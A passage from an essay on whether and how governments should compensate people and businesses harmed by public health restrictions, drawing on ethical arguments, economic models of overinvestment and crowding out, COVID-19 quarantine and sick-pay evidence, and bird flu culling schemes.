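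It is less clear whether the farmer with the infected flock is owed compensation. Holm argues that when people become infected, it is largely bad luck. He imagines someone who catches flu on a crowded bus. She chose to take the bus and picked one of the last two seats, but somebody else chose to go to work ill, and the bus was crowded because public transport was poorly funded. It would be strange to call the result her choice. This argument fits a farmer less well, because she decides how to house her birds and how carefully to keep wild ones out. It is also unclear whether Nozick's principle applies to her. The principle covers ordinary activities that nearly everyone does, and he admitted that the result depends on how one describes the activity. The farmer's activity could be described as keeping poultry, which few people do, or as earning a living, which nearly everyone does. Nozick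 thought that someone might deserve compensation if the forbidden activity was the only way she could earn a living.

Michelman's reasoning allows a more exact answer, because it concerns losses that a government chooses to inflict. The farmer has a good claim for birds that would have lived without the cull, but a poor one for birds that the virus had killed or was about to kill. She also has a better claim for sheds built before bird flu became a regular threat than for those built afterwards. The ostriches that marksmen shot had survived for more than ten months after the positive test, so the order caused most of that loss. But the owners had negligently failed to report the deaths. Reducing their payment for that neglect seems fairer than denying it entirely, unless the delay spread the disease to others.

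### Full value or protection from hardship

People who agree that the public owes compensation may still disagree widely about how much. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, finds three measures in Nozick's book. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a waiter has to stay home for ten days. *Full compensation* is the least that would leave him no worse off, which is 1,500. *Market compensation* is the price the two sides might have bargained their way to, which could be 2,500 if his neighbours would have paid up to 4,000 to keep him at home. *Compensation for disadvantage* covers only the losses that leave him badly off by ordinary standards, perhaps 600 for rent and food.

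For most bans on risky activity, Nozick required compensation only for disadvantage. He did not think that losing one's most profitable option counted as a disadvantage, and he admitted he had no theory of what did. Toby Handfield concludes that the standard must be objective, so a person with unusual tastes gets no more than anyone else. Handfield also notes that Nozick would pay nothing to someone who threatens to do something dangerous only to be paid not to do it. That would rule out paying a company that started a dangerous project in order to be paid to stop.

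Reciprocity seems to require more than minimal support. According to *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics*, what society owes should be in proportion to the sacrifice, and food and water will often not be enough for someone who loses company and freedom of movement for weeks. Two of the ethical grounds Holm lists support different amounts of compensation. A duty to make up for harm one has caused supports paying for the whole loss, while a duty of beneficence supports help mainly when the loss seriously reduces someone's welfare. Economists add that promising full compensation encourages people to invest too much in things a government may have to restrict.

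Actual schemes mix the two approaches. After SARS, Canada paid quarantined workers flat weekly rates of C$400 if they worked full-time and C$200 if they worked part-time. Holm reports that during the 2015 MERS outbreak, South Korea supplied food and then paid for lost income according to family size. South Korea's COVID-19 measures also gave small businesses a statutory remedy for losses from government orders, according to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*.

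Payment by need has its own problems, because officials have to decide who is badly off enough to qualify. Holm describes an English boy who developed severe narcolepsy after a pandemic flu vaccine. The government agreed that he would be disabled enough for compensation once he had to live independently, but refused to pay while he was at school and living with his parents. The family won only after going to the Court of Appeal.

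Nevertheless, protection from hardship has broader support than compensation for full value. Each of these arguments supports helping a waiter who cannot pay his rent, and beneficence supports helping him even if he was careless. The case for full value depends on who caused the danger and what they knew when they invested, so it is strong for the owner of a healthy flock and weak for a company that went ahead after clear warnings. A wealthy company has no claim to protection from hardship, so the public owes it nothing if any claim it has to full value fails because it created the risk.

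## The view that payment is neither owed nor necessary, and can do harm

Some people would deny compensation to many of the people and companies that face restrictions, not just to a company that ignored clear warnings. They say that owners have no right to continue a dangerous activity, so stopping it takes nothing they were entitled to, and that promising compensation encourages people to build things a government may have to ban. They also think that people obey rules they consider fair without being paid, and that payment can weaken their sense of duty to obey.

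### Making the source pay

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed raising the price of an action to cover the harm it does to other people, as Carattini (2016) explains. If a factory's smoke does $50 of damage for each tonne of goods, the factory should pay $50 a tonne. The *polluter-pays principle* turns this idea into a rule that whoever causes pollution should pay to prevent it and clean it up. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the principle in 1972, partly to stop governments from subsidising their own industries' pollution controls. It is also Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration, directly after the precautionary principle.

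Paying the factory 50 for each tonne it *doesn't* make would also give it a reason to cut production. But the payment would make owning a dirty factory more profitable, so more people would want to open one, whereas a charge would discourage them.

American courts have sometimes reasoned similarly. *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) describes a Kansas brewery owner who sought compensation after the state banned brewing. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1887 because a state could forbid uses of property that it considered harmful to the public. Miceli and Segerson also cite the law professor Joseph Sax, who argued in 1971 that a government owes nothing when it regulates costs that people impose on others. The economist Daniel Bromley likewise saw compensation in these cases as paying people for no longer being able to harm others.

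But somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Americans once treated wetlands as nuisances to get rid of, but many now value them for flood control and wildlife. When the federal government argued that filling a wetland was a nuisance, the US Claims Court replied that an activity does not become a nuisance merely because Congress restricts it, since otherwise any government could avoid paying by passing a law.

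Precautionary restrictions pose a serious difficulty for the polluter-pays principle, because nobody has yet shown that the restricted activity does any harm. A company whose banned chemical turns out to be safe has polluted nothing. Supporters of the principle can answer that imposing a serious risk is already a wrong, as when someone fires a gun over a crowd and misses. That seems right for a large risk that the company knew about, but nearly every activity carries some small risk to others. The principle is therefore a good reason not to compensate those who profit from creating a risk and had fair warning, but it does not apply to a healthy traveller who happened to sit near an infected one.

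### Compensation as an invitation to build

Suppose a company can spend 100 on a project that will be worth 120 if the government allows it and nothing if the government bans it. The chance of a ban is 30 percent. On average the project is worth 84, or 70 percent of 120, so it should not be built. But if the government promises to pay the full 120 after a ban, the company gets 120 whatever happens and makes a profit of 20. Taxpayers lose 36 on average, so the combined loss is 16.

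| If the company builds | Company's average gain | Taxpayers' average gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −16 | 0 | −16 |
| Government refunds the cost of 100 | +14 | −30 | −16 |
| Government pays the full value of 120 | +20 | −36 | −16 |
| Private insurance for 120, at a premium of 36 | −16 | 0 | −16 |

Even partial compensation can cause the problem. In this example, any payment above about 44 percent of the full value makes the project profitable for the company.

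Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, studied compensation for land that a government might take for public use. They concluded that paying nothing is efficient, and paying in full is not, as long as the decision to take the land does not depend on how the owner has used it. If the owner's investment can affect the decision, neither rule is efficient in general. An owner who expects no payment might, for example, put up a large building so that officials take the emptier plot next door.

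The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow extended the argument to changes in government policy in general. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that uncertainty about future government policy resembles other kinds of uncertainty in many respects. Governments normally leave markets to balance protection from risk against the incentive to avoid it, and he thought this usually seemed more efficient for policy changes too. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compares a company facing a possible ban to someone building on a flood plain. People will build too many houses there if the government pays for flooded ones, just as companies will make too much of a product if the government pays them when it turns out to be harmful.

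Kaplow would sometimes go further and charge the company for harm it did before the ban. If a product was dangerous all along, the prospect of being charged gives its maker a reason to look for the danger early. He would not charge the company if the harm came from a change in circumstances, as when a product interferes with a technology invented years later.

Insurance, the last row of the table, need not distort the decision, because an insurer can charge more for a riskier project. When the insurer cannot observe the investment, it can sell partial cover, which leaves the owner some reason to be careful. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow (1989) uses a formal model to show that government payments do worse than private cover even when the insurer cannot observe the investment. The owner and the insurer both ignore the share of the loss that the government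 will pay, so the owner buys too much cover and invests too much.

Kaplow also rejects arguments based on what investors expected, which mattered a good deal to Michelman. What investors can reasonably expect depends on whether governments usually pay, so expectations cannot settle whether governments *should* pay. This is a fair criticism of relying on expectations alone, but Michelman's brickmaker also complained that he had harmed nobody when he set up.

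The distortion also depends on how likely the ban looked when the company invested. If the chance had been 1 percent, the project would have been worth 118.8 on average, and the company should have built it with or without compensation. The promise of compensation changes the decision only when the chance of a ban is above one in six. A company that can choose the size of its project may still build slightly too much at lower odds, but the waste will be small. The argument is therefore strongest against compensating investors who could see a restriction coming. It gives almost no reason to deny quarantine pay to waiters, since hardly anyone becomes a waiter to get it. Poultry keepers fall in between, and some farmers have exploited payments for diseased animals.

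### What happens when restrictions are free to the government

One reply is that compensation affects governments' incentives too. An agency that never pays for the birds it kills may kill too many, because the loss does not appear in its budget. Economists call this *fiscal illusion*, and Blume and colleagues accept that additional compensation may be necessary to correct it. In *Compensation for Takings* (1998), Blume and Rubinfeld likewise note that wider compensation would put more of the actual cost of regulating on the regulator's budget.

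Kaplow answers that a government doesn't collect the benefits of its rules either, so it might do too little if it had to pay all the costs. He adds that the losers from takings are usually few and easy to organise, so officials already hear from them. An agency that wants a larger budget might even welcome the duty to pay. He cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, which found that federal highway funding tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. This suggests that having to pay discourages governments, but it doesn't show whether the discouraged projects were worth having.

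Another reply is that the market protects some parties much better than others. A large company's shareholders usually own shares in many other companies, so a ban on one product affects only a small part of their wealth. A poultry keeper may have all her wealth in one flock. She may underestimate the danger, as people do with floods, or find that nobody will insure her. Insurers have particular trouble when a company knows more than they do about the hidden dangers of its product. The companies most at risk are the most eager to buy insurance, which pushes up premiums and drives safer companies away.

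Kaplow's preferred remedy in such cases is compulsory insurance with premiums that rise with the risk. A poultry keeper beside a lake full of wild ducks would pay more than one on a dry hill, and both would receive money after a cull. This is a substantial concession, because it accepts paying keepers and rules out only free protection at taxpayers' expense. A levy on poultry farmers based on where and how they keep their birds would meet much of his objection.

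Refusing to pay can also distort what owners do. Miceli and Segerson note that a landowner who fears an uncompensated restriction may cut down her trees before anyone declares them a habitat, or hide the presence of an endangered species. The keeper who sells her sick birds quickly does much the same. The flood-plain comparison leaves this out, because no one relies on the householder to report a coming flood.

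The logic of overinvestment also does not show how large the waste is. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that opponents of compensation have paid little attention to this question, and that the waste is probably negligible. In *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, Miceli (2007) constructs a model in which landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. Kaplow complained in 2003 that readers of his 1986 article had ignored its qualifications, though he partly blamed his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". The arithmetic in the project example is sound, but the example justifies refusing compensation only where investors can foresee the restriction and would respond to the promise of payment.

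If a government is going to help the losers anyway, money is better than exemptions and delays, according to Kaplow's analysis. A company compensated for a banned product stops making it, while an exempt company continues.

### Why people obey without payment

Most people follow most rules without anyone paying them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had a right to be obeyed reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught, and people's own sense of right and wrong mattered even more.

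Tyler also asked about their dealings with the police and courts. People who felt officials had treated them fairly tended to think better of the authorities afterwards, even if the decision had gone against them. He called this kind of fairness *procedural justice*, which includes giving people a chance to explain themselves, applying the rules evenly and treating everyone with respect. In the compliance condition, fair treatment raises M, the weight of duty and reputation, and it usually costs less than buying a flock. The Canadian inspectors ordered the ostrich cull within an hour of the test result, which gave the owners little chance to put their case first.

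Tyler relied on what people said about themselves, but Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov used movement data in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (2020). They compared European regions before and after governments announced lockdowns, and measured trust in politicians with pre-pandemic surveys. People in regions with more trust cut non-essential trips significantly more, and the difference grew as the rules became stricter. But trust is not quite the same as fair procedure, and trusting regions may differ in other ways, such as how many residents can work from home. The study is better evidence that trust and compliance are correlated than that a government can quickly raise compliance by behaving fairly.

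Having a say in a decision may also help. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, reports that direct participation through referendums in Switzerland tends to strengthen civic virtue. But Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, found that people considered a lottery an acceptable way to choose a nuclear waste site only if every site in the draw was an efficient choice.

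Fair treatment cannot always replace money, because a polite official with a good explanation does not help a household that cannot pay its rent. Refusing to pay can itself seem unfair, as it did to many of the Australians who had to pay for their own hotel quarantine. Where people feel that way, paying them may help make the rule legitimate.

### When money weakens duty

Economists usually assume that an offer of money adds to people's other reasons for doing something. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that it can instead weaken those reasons, and that paying blood donors makes people less willing to give. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow disagreed because they expected the effect of a payment to add to that of altruism, as Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) recall in *The Cost of Price Incentives*. In the compliance condition, Solow and Arrow would hold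 M fixed as k rises, whereas Titmuss thought that raising k could make M fall.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested the effect of compensation in Switzerland, where officials were looking for a place to store nuclear waste. They asked 305 residents of a possible host community whether they would accept the facility, and 50.8 percent said yes. When they asked the same people again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The offers ranged from about $2,000 to $6,500 per person a year. Interviewers then raised the offer to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

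These drops are large, but the question was hypothetical, so nobody had to live with the waste or turn down actual money. Some people may also take a payment as a sign that a facility is more dangerous than they had thought, although the researchers did not find that payment changed how residents judged the risk.

Later studies have produced mixed results. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered some Swedish students about $7 to become blood donors. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment and 30 percent with it, but payment had no significant effect among men. In *Monetary Incentives Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2021), a randomised trial in Sweden, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that an offer of about $24 raised vaccination by 4.2 percentage points, from a base of about 72 percent. That trial is closer to a public health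 rule than the Swiss survey is, and it measured what people did. Crowding out probably happens, but a government should not assume that every payment will cause it.

There is also reason to doubt that the Swiss result applies to quarantine pay. The residents were deciding whether their community should take on a burden for the country. Agreeing would not have left them short of that month's rent, so the money looked like a price for their consent, and someone who had been willing to do her share might resent the suggestion that her consent could be bought. A health official has already told a waiter in quarantine to stay at home, so he is not selling his consent. If he loses 1,500 in wages and receives 1,500, the payment covers his loss without giving him a profit for doing his duty.

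How officials describe the payment may also matter. Offering a bonus of 500 on top of normal wages to anyone who isolates could make isolation sound like a job that people are free to turn down. Telling people "We will cover your wages while you stay at home" presents staying at home as settled and the money as help. In the Swedish blood study, women who could give their $7 to charity were as willing to donate as those who were offered nothing, which suggests that they minded what taking the money would imply about them. Replacing a documented loss at the same rate for everyone need not raise a similar doubt. A payment that rises with how hard the recipient bargains, like one that buys off an industry's opposition, looks much more like a price.

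## Evidence from quarantine: whether replacing wages keeps people at home

During the COVID-19 pandemic, British officials who wanted better support for people in isolation cited a survey from Israel. Bodas and Peleg (2020) describe its first two rounds in *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation*. In the last week of February 2020, when Israel had five confirmed cases and more than 5,000 people in home quarantine, they questioned 563 adults from an online panel. They asked each person whether they would stay in quarantine at a medical official's request if the state compensated them for lost wages, and then whether they would if it did not. With compensation, 94 percent said yes, and without it, fewer than 57 percent did.

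They asked 511 other people the same questions in the third week of March, when Israel had 677 confirmed cases and about 60,000 people in quarantine. Bodas, Wine and Peleg repeated the questions in later waves for *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling as COVID-19 becomes a chronic threat* (2023).

| Percentage of respondents | February 2020 | March 2020 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
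| Would isolate with compensation | 94 | 96 | 81 |
| Would isolate without compensation | 57 | 71 | 38 |
| Would refuse without compensation | 11 | 7 | 29 |
| Very worried about COVID-19 | 50 | 67 | 42 |
| Strongly trust the health ministry's instructions | 53 | 75 | 25 |

The gap between the answers with and without pay shrank from 37 points to 24 in about a month, while people became more worried and more trusting. In the compliance condition, a higher perceived threat partly substituted for payment. By January 2022, when the milder Omicron variant was spreading and trust had collapsed, the gap had grown to 43 points. If these answers predict behaviour, a government that loses people's trust will have to pay more for the same adherence.

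That assumption is doubtful, because each person was asked about isolating with pay and then immediately about isolating without it, which made the contrast obvious. Someone who thought the state ought to pay could protest by answering "maybe" to the second question. In February, about a third of respondents were undecided about isolating without pay, three times as many as refused outright. Across both rounds, people with above-average incomes were overrepresented among the undecided, which would be surprising if the answers mostly reflected hardship.

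Unemployed respondents presumably had few wages to lose, yet 20 percent of them would not commit to isolating without compensation, compared with 37 percent of employees. This 17-point difference may reflect the effect of lost wages better than the headline drop of 37 points, but the two samples included only 79 unemployed people, who may have differed from employees in other ways.

### What people said and what they did

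In British surveys, fewer people reported staying home with symptoms than said they would. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 surveys from March 2020 to January 2021, as part of the CORSAIR project. About 70 percent of people without symptoms said they would not leave home if they developed them, but 20 percent of those with symptoms in the past week said they had stayed in since the symptoms began. From October 2020 the surveys also asked when people with symptoms had first gone out, and 42.5 percent said they had not done so during the ten days they were required to isolate.

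Some people who went out did little harm. The surveys counted a walk in an empty park as a failure to isolate, and *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* cites interviews in which people went out to exercise but kept away from others. The gap between intention and behaviour is still wide enough to cast doubt on the Israeli percentages, which do not show that paying wages would get 94 percent of people to stay at home.

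Money was only one of many reasons people gave for going out. They could choose several, and 21.5 percent had gone out to buy groceries or medicine, 15.8 percent to work, 14.8 percent to exercise, 14.5 percent because they thought their symptoms were only mild, and 12.2 percent because they were bored. Smith and colleagues scored financial hardship from 3 to 15 by asking whether people were struggling to make ends meet, skipping meals or finding their living situation difficult. Each extra point was associated with 9 percent lower odds of full isolation. But in the smaller sample that allowed for the ten-day limit, hardship made almost no difference.

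### The £500 payment

On 28 September 2020 England made isolation a legal duty and began offering £500 to some of those who had to isolate. Applicants had to be employed or self-employed, unable to work from home, about to lose income and receiving certain means-tested benefits. Councils also had a discretionary fund for which they could set other criteria. One in five low-paid workers got no sick pay at all, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

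Workers had to apply to the council, which could refuse them, so a care worker deciding whether to stay at home could not be sure of getting the money. The UK Health Security Agency listed this uncertainty as a possible barrier to isolation, along with the fact that £500 did not always cover what people lost.

The Joint Biosecurity Centre's *Improving testing and self-isolation adherence in low-income groups* (2023) estimated the £500 payment's effect on testing. It compared people who received the payment after contact tracers identified them as contacts of a case with other identified contacts who had applied unsuccessfully or not applied. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it estimated that recipients later took 18 percent more tests. Since few people in either group tested often, this amounts to about one extra test a month for every 67 recipients.

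The analysts knew each person's age, sex and ethnicity, but had to infer income from the person's neighbourhood. They could not rule out that people who fill in council forms are also more likely to take tests. They did not measure isolation, so they estimated how many deaths the scheme might prevent by assuming that it increased isolation about as much as it increased testing. They called this a thought experiment.

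Local pilots in 2021 measured isolation and found no clear increase. For four weeks, Kirklees in West Yorkshire replaced all lost income, up to £1,000, for people earning £26,000 a year or less, with a minimum payment of £500. *Kirklees self-isolation pilot* compares the area with a weighted mix of similar councils and reports no statistically significant effect on isolation, testing or applications for the payment. Wandsworth and Lambeth, two London boroughs, opened the payment to people earning up to £30,000, but neither applications nor overall compliance increased.

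For 40 days, Bradford raised the earnings limit for its quarantine payment from £350 to £500 a week. Full compliance there rose from 59.3 to 63.9 percent, while it fell from 64.7 to 61.0 percent elsewhere, according to *Impact evaluation of a temporary raise in the wage eligibility threshold*. The UK Health Security Agency counts this as a positive effect. But the later Bradford figure is based on 338 people, and applications for the payment did not increase. The offer may have reassured people who never claimed it, but it is hard to attribute much of the improvement to the money itself.

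These pilots compared a larger or more widely available payment with the existing £500, so they cannot show what would have happened with no payment. They would also have missed quite large effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot makes one in ten isolating people newly eligible, and that the money raises the share of that group staying at home from 40 to 60 percent. The area's overall rate then rises by only two percentage points, which evaluators could easily mistake for ordinary weekly fluctuation. *Preface by Professor Dame Theresa Marteau* concludes that the 16 pilots seemed to leave isolation rates "largely unchanged", but warns that small local schemes had little statistical power.

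Practical help did not do much better. Greater Manchester offered tailored support that reached more than 45,000 people, with no detectable effect on compliance. Newham offered hotel rooms to people in crowded homes, and fewer than 50 accepted. The programme's only randomised trial was in Havering, where staff visited people at home twice during their ten days of isolation. The visits improved compliance but did not lead more people to claim the £500. People may have stayed in because the visitors encouraged them, or because they expected a visit.

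### Sick leave through the employer

Studies of American sick leave offer more support for payment. *Associations Between a New York City Paid Sick Leave Mandate* reports that 29 percent of American workers and 68 percent of low-wage workers were ineligible for paid sick leave in 2019. The federal government filled part of this gap in March 2020 by requiring employers with fewer than 500 workers to give 80 hours of paid leave to any worker in quarantine or with COVID-19 symptoms, according to *Has the COVID-19 Pandemic Accelerated the Future of Work*. The requirement expired at the end of the year.

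Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth (2020) used the fact that some states already had sick leave laws of their own. They compared the change in confirmed cases in states where workers gained a new right to leave with the change in states where workers already had one. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as national news, drops out of the comparison. They estimated that the law prevented about 400 confirmed cases per state per day, or one for every 1,300 workers, as Patel, Fernandes and Sridhar report in *How can we improve self-isolation and quarantine for covid-19?*

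The comparison depends on the two groups of states otherwise following similar paths. The epidemic reached different states at different times in the spring of 2020, so a difference in timing could look like an effect of the law. Pichler and his co-authors also counted cases rather than measuring whether people stayed home. Andersen and colleagues studied the same law more directly, using phone location data to see where people were. Bodas and Peleg cite that study as evidence that compensation makes people more likely to isolate.

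The federal law exempted large companies, but Olive Garden expanded its paid sick leave anyway under intense public pressure. *Olive Garden's Expansion Of Paid Sick Leave During COVID-19* (Schneider, Harknett and Vivas-Portillo, 2021) used surveys of 10,306 food service workers from 2017 to the autumn of 2020 to compare the change at Olive Garden with the change at other employers. It found that the new leave reduced the share of employees who worked while sick. Olive Garden's workers are unlikely to have suddenly become more conscientious than workers elsewhere, so the leave itself is the likeliest explanation.

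Paid sick leave seemed to work better than the British pilots. One reason may be that workers with paid leave know about it beforehand and get the money in their usual pay, without having to persuade a council that they qualify. Leave also gives them permission to be absent, which might matter more than the money to someone who worries more about her manager's reaction than about paying the rent. Both studies therefore show the effect of paid leave, which is slightly different from the effect of payment. Sick workers also have reasons to stay home that healthy workers in quarantine do not.

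### Payment alongside fines and checks

Few governments relied on payment alone. Patel and colleagues compared policies in 20 countries as of early 2021, and most combined some support with checks and fines. The amounts below are in pounds.

| Country | Financial support | Checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | £270 a month, plus supplies worth £40 | App or two calls a day, and random visits | Up to £6,000 |
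| Taiwan | £25 a day | Two checks a day and location tracking | Up to £3,800 |
| Finland | All lost income | Police investigate reported violations | Fine based on income, or up to three months in prison |
| France | 90 percent of salary, plus an allowance | Occasional home visits | None |
| England | £500 for people on low incomes | Follow-up calls and some police checks | £1,000, rising to £10,000 |

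South Korea had a median of 36,561 people in quarantine each day and recorded about six violations, or 1.6 for every 10,000 people. Its payment of £270 was well below a month's wages for most workers. Close checking probably explains much of the low violation rate, which leaves out anyone who broke quarantine without getting caught. Norway offered sick pay at 80 percent of salary, but a study there found that 65 percent of the people who should have isolated had not. Patel and colleagues list police checks and fines for Norway, but no daily calls or tracking app like South Korea's.

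New York City offered money, food delivery, medical supplies, hotel rooms and pet care, and only 2 percent of people refused the help. Staff making random visits found 82 to 87 percent of people at home. These figures are preliminary, but they come from direct checks rather than survey answers. Patel and colleagues reasonably take New York as evidence for comprehensive support, but the visits that measured compliance may also have increased it. Across 20 countries that differed in their epidemics, politics and public trust in officials, nobody can work out how much the money contributed.

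### People who would rather not know

In England, people who tested positive for COVID-19 were legally required to stay at home. In an invented example, a worker with a cough would lose £600 by isolating. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she has COVID-19, she can expect taking a test to cost her £120 on average. If she is 90 percent sure, the expected cost is £540. The people most likely to be infected therefore have the strongest financial reason not to get tested, like the poultry keeper who is nearly sure that the birds have flu. A guaranteed £500 after a positive result would reduce the expected losses to £20 and £90. A larger fine for breaking isolation could instead discourage testing, because a worker who knows she can't afford to stay at home can avoid the fine by not taking the test.

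Poorer people tested less. The Joint Biosecurity Centre published figures from a University College London survey in which 65 percent of people with household incomes below £16,000 had never sought a test when they had symptoms, compared with 48 percent of those above £60,000. An evaluation of mass testing in Liverpool, cited by Patel and colleagues, concluded that fear of not having enough support to isolate was a major barrier to testing, mostly in deprived areas. In San Francisco, where health workers brought groceries and other help to people in isolation, about one in ten named more contacts than they had in their first interview. This suggests support can also improve disclosure, but people in the Bradford pilot named fewer contacts after the council widened the payment.

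Even so, lost wages are unlikely to be the main reason people went untested. Only 18 percent of people with symptoms in the CORSAIR surveys had requested a test. The most common reason for not requesting one, given by 20.9 percent, was that they did not think they had COVID-19. Many others said their symptoms were mild or had improved, and ten percent worried about how colleagues or employers would react to a positive result. Some people may have believed they only had a cold because it was convenient, and they would have given the same survey answer as people who were honestly mistaken.

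The UK Health Security Agency had similar worries about enforcement. It thought that giving the police a larger role would probably make people more reluctant to take tests, particularly in the most disadvantaged groups. Patel and colleagues made much the same point in a draft of their comparison, *International approaches to covid-19 self-isolation and quarantine* (2021), and added that nobody had thoroughly evaluated strict penalties.

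### How much of the problem is money

In the University College London survey, 59 percent of people who had learned that they had been in contact with someone with symptoms said they had then stayed at home for at least ten days. The figure was 45 percent for households with incomes below £16,000 and 74 percent for those above £60,000. Suppose that lost income explained this whole difference, and that the right payment would get everyone to behave like the richest group. As a rough estimate, the share who did not stay at home for ten days would then fall by about half among the poorest, from 55 to 26 percent, and by a little over a third in the whole sample, from 41 to 26 percent.

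Those estimates are probably too high, because poorer respondents may also have been younger or had less room to isolate at home. People with higher incomes don't always take more precautions, either. *Assessment of Quarantine Understanding and Adherence to Lockdown Measures* reports that in Palestine they took fewer at home. The CORSAIR surveys suggest a lower figure, since about one in six people who broke isolation had gone out to work, and some of them may have gone because a hospital or shop was short of staff. A fair guess is that money explained between a sixth and a third of the failures to isolate in Britain, and at most about half among the poorest households.

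Much of the rest seems to come from doubt that isolation is necessary. In the Netherlands, about 95 percent of people said they would isolate if they tested positive, 84 percent if someone in their household did, and 43 percent if a close contact did. This 52-point drop is larger than the effect of removing compensation in any round of the Israeli survey in the table. These figures measure only intentions, but they suggest that healthy people who may have been exposed, for whom isolation is most clearly a precaution, need a convincing reason to stay at home as well as the means to do so.

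Wage replacement is likely to have the most effect on low-paid people who have no sick pay or savings and can't work from home. They should know before they take a test that they will get the money, and it should arrive before their rent is due. An office worker who can work from home on full salary loses little by isolating, so paying her £500 would do almost nothing to keep her there.

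## Evidence from animal disease: whether payment makes owners report

Animal disease is a better test than quarantine of whether people will disclose a problem without payment. Contact tracers usually have a name and phone number for each person who should be isolating, but a vet looking for bird flu may not know which farm to visit, and the owner of a small flock can sell or eat the birds before anyone arrives.

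Governments have long assumed that owners won't report sick animals without compensation. Britain began paying the owners of cattle slaughtered for cattle plague under an act of 1866, and the United States followed in 1884. In 2003 and 2004, H5N1, a strain of bird flu that sometimes kills people, spread through poultry in several Asian countries. The World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a food policy institute and the world animal health body then produced a guide to paying for culled birds. *Enhancing Control of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Developing Countries through Compensation* (2006) aims first to get owners to report early and hand over their birds, and second to make good their losses.

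The guide draws on existing literature, interviews with officials, visits to Egypt, Indonesia and Vietnam, and an online consultation of 200 experts. It acknowledges that little existing work confirmed that higher payments are associated with more reporting, "even if this is what we would predict". Rigorous evidence that higher payments control disease was even scarcer, although case studies suggested that low payments help it spread. Most of the guide's advice is therefore expert judgement.

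### Who gets paid, for what and how soon

Compensation normally goes to the owner of the birds, who may not be their keeper. On many commercial farms, a company owns the flock and a contract grower provides the sheds and labour. The American government has generally paid the company and encouraged it to share some of the money with the grower. The World Bank warned that in poorer countries the grower might receive none of it. She is likely to be the first to notice sick birds, so a scheme could pay full value for the flock and still give her no reason to report them. The guide suggests splitting the payment, with the grower's share based on the days she has worked. A hired farmworker is in an even worse position, because compensation for dead birds does not replace his wages while the sheds are empty.

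Public schemes also usually cover only *direct losses*, which are the birds themselves and sometimes the cost of disposal and cleaning. They usually leave out *consequential losses*, which are the farmer's other losses, such as those from empty sheds and bans on moving animals. They also usually leave out *indirect losses*, which fall on other businesses, such as feed sellers and hotels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flock is worth 5,000 and the empty sheds will cost the farmer another 3,000. A government that pays "100 percent" of the flock's value covers only five-eighths of what the farmer loses by reporting.

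A farmer can also spread disease without hiding anything. *The Impact of Farmers' Strategic Behavior* models farmers who sell their animals early because they expect officials to restrict movement in their area. They break no rule and may not know that the animals are infected. The proposed remedy is to pay farms inside the restricted zone, but the government must announce the payment before farmers decide whether to sell. During an outbreak of bluetongue, a cattle and sheep disease, between 2006 and 2008, France aimed its aid at farmers who depended on selling livestock.

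Most schemes pay nothing for birds that die before the culling team arrives. This rewards quick reporting only if officials also respond quickly. Chickens with H5N1 die within about 72 hours of showing symptoms, so an owner on a remote farm can report the disease immediately and still have no live birds left when the team arrives. *Responding to Global Public Bads*, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's review of the Bank's bird flu projects from 2006 to 2013, found that more birds had died than officials had culled on 61 percent of the Nigerian farms affected. In Nepal, a cull had to wait for a foreign laboratory and the cabinet, and a farmer might recover 20 percent of what he had spent on the flock. The 2006 guide recommends paying small farmers in poor countries something for dead birds, though much less than for live ones.

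Delay also reduces the value of a payment. The guide advises paying small farmers within 24 hours of a cull. In one Southeast Asian country, which it does not name, farmers reportedly handed over a significantly larger share of their birds when paid within a day than when they waited six weeks or more. Vietnamese farmers had another reason to discount the official rate. Some told Delabouglise and colleagues that government vets treated their own relatives better, and that owners might have to pay extra fees to report a disease. *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* describes similar trouble in Vietnam when that disease arrived in 2019, including changing rules, heavy paperwork and long delays.

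### Why the advice was 75 to 90 percent

At a World Bank seminar in February 2007, Anni McLeod of the FAO advised governments to pay more than 50 percent of a bird's market value, and ideally 75 to 90 percent, according to the summary in the bank's *GDLN Third Seminar Series on Avian and Human Influenza, Compensation Policies* (2016). The rate had to be high enough to attract owners but not so high that it encouraged over-reporting. The 2006 guide suggests 75 percent where people can easily move birds or outbreaks keep recurring, and 90 percent where officials control movement well. A country facing its first outbreak might pay up to 100 percent, because a fast response could stop the disease from becoming established.

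If compensation is too low, owners may conceal disease or hand over only part of the flock. In one Southeast Asian country that paid 15 percent of market value, farmers handed over their young and scrawny birds and sold the best ones, even though those were diseased.

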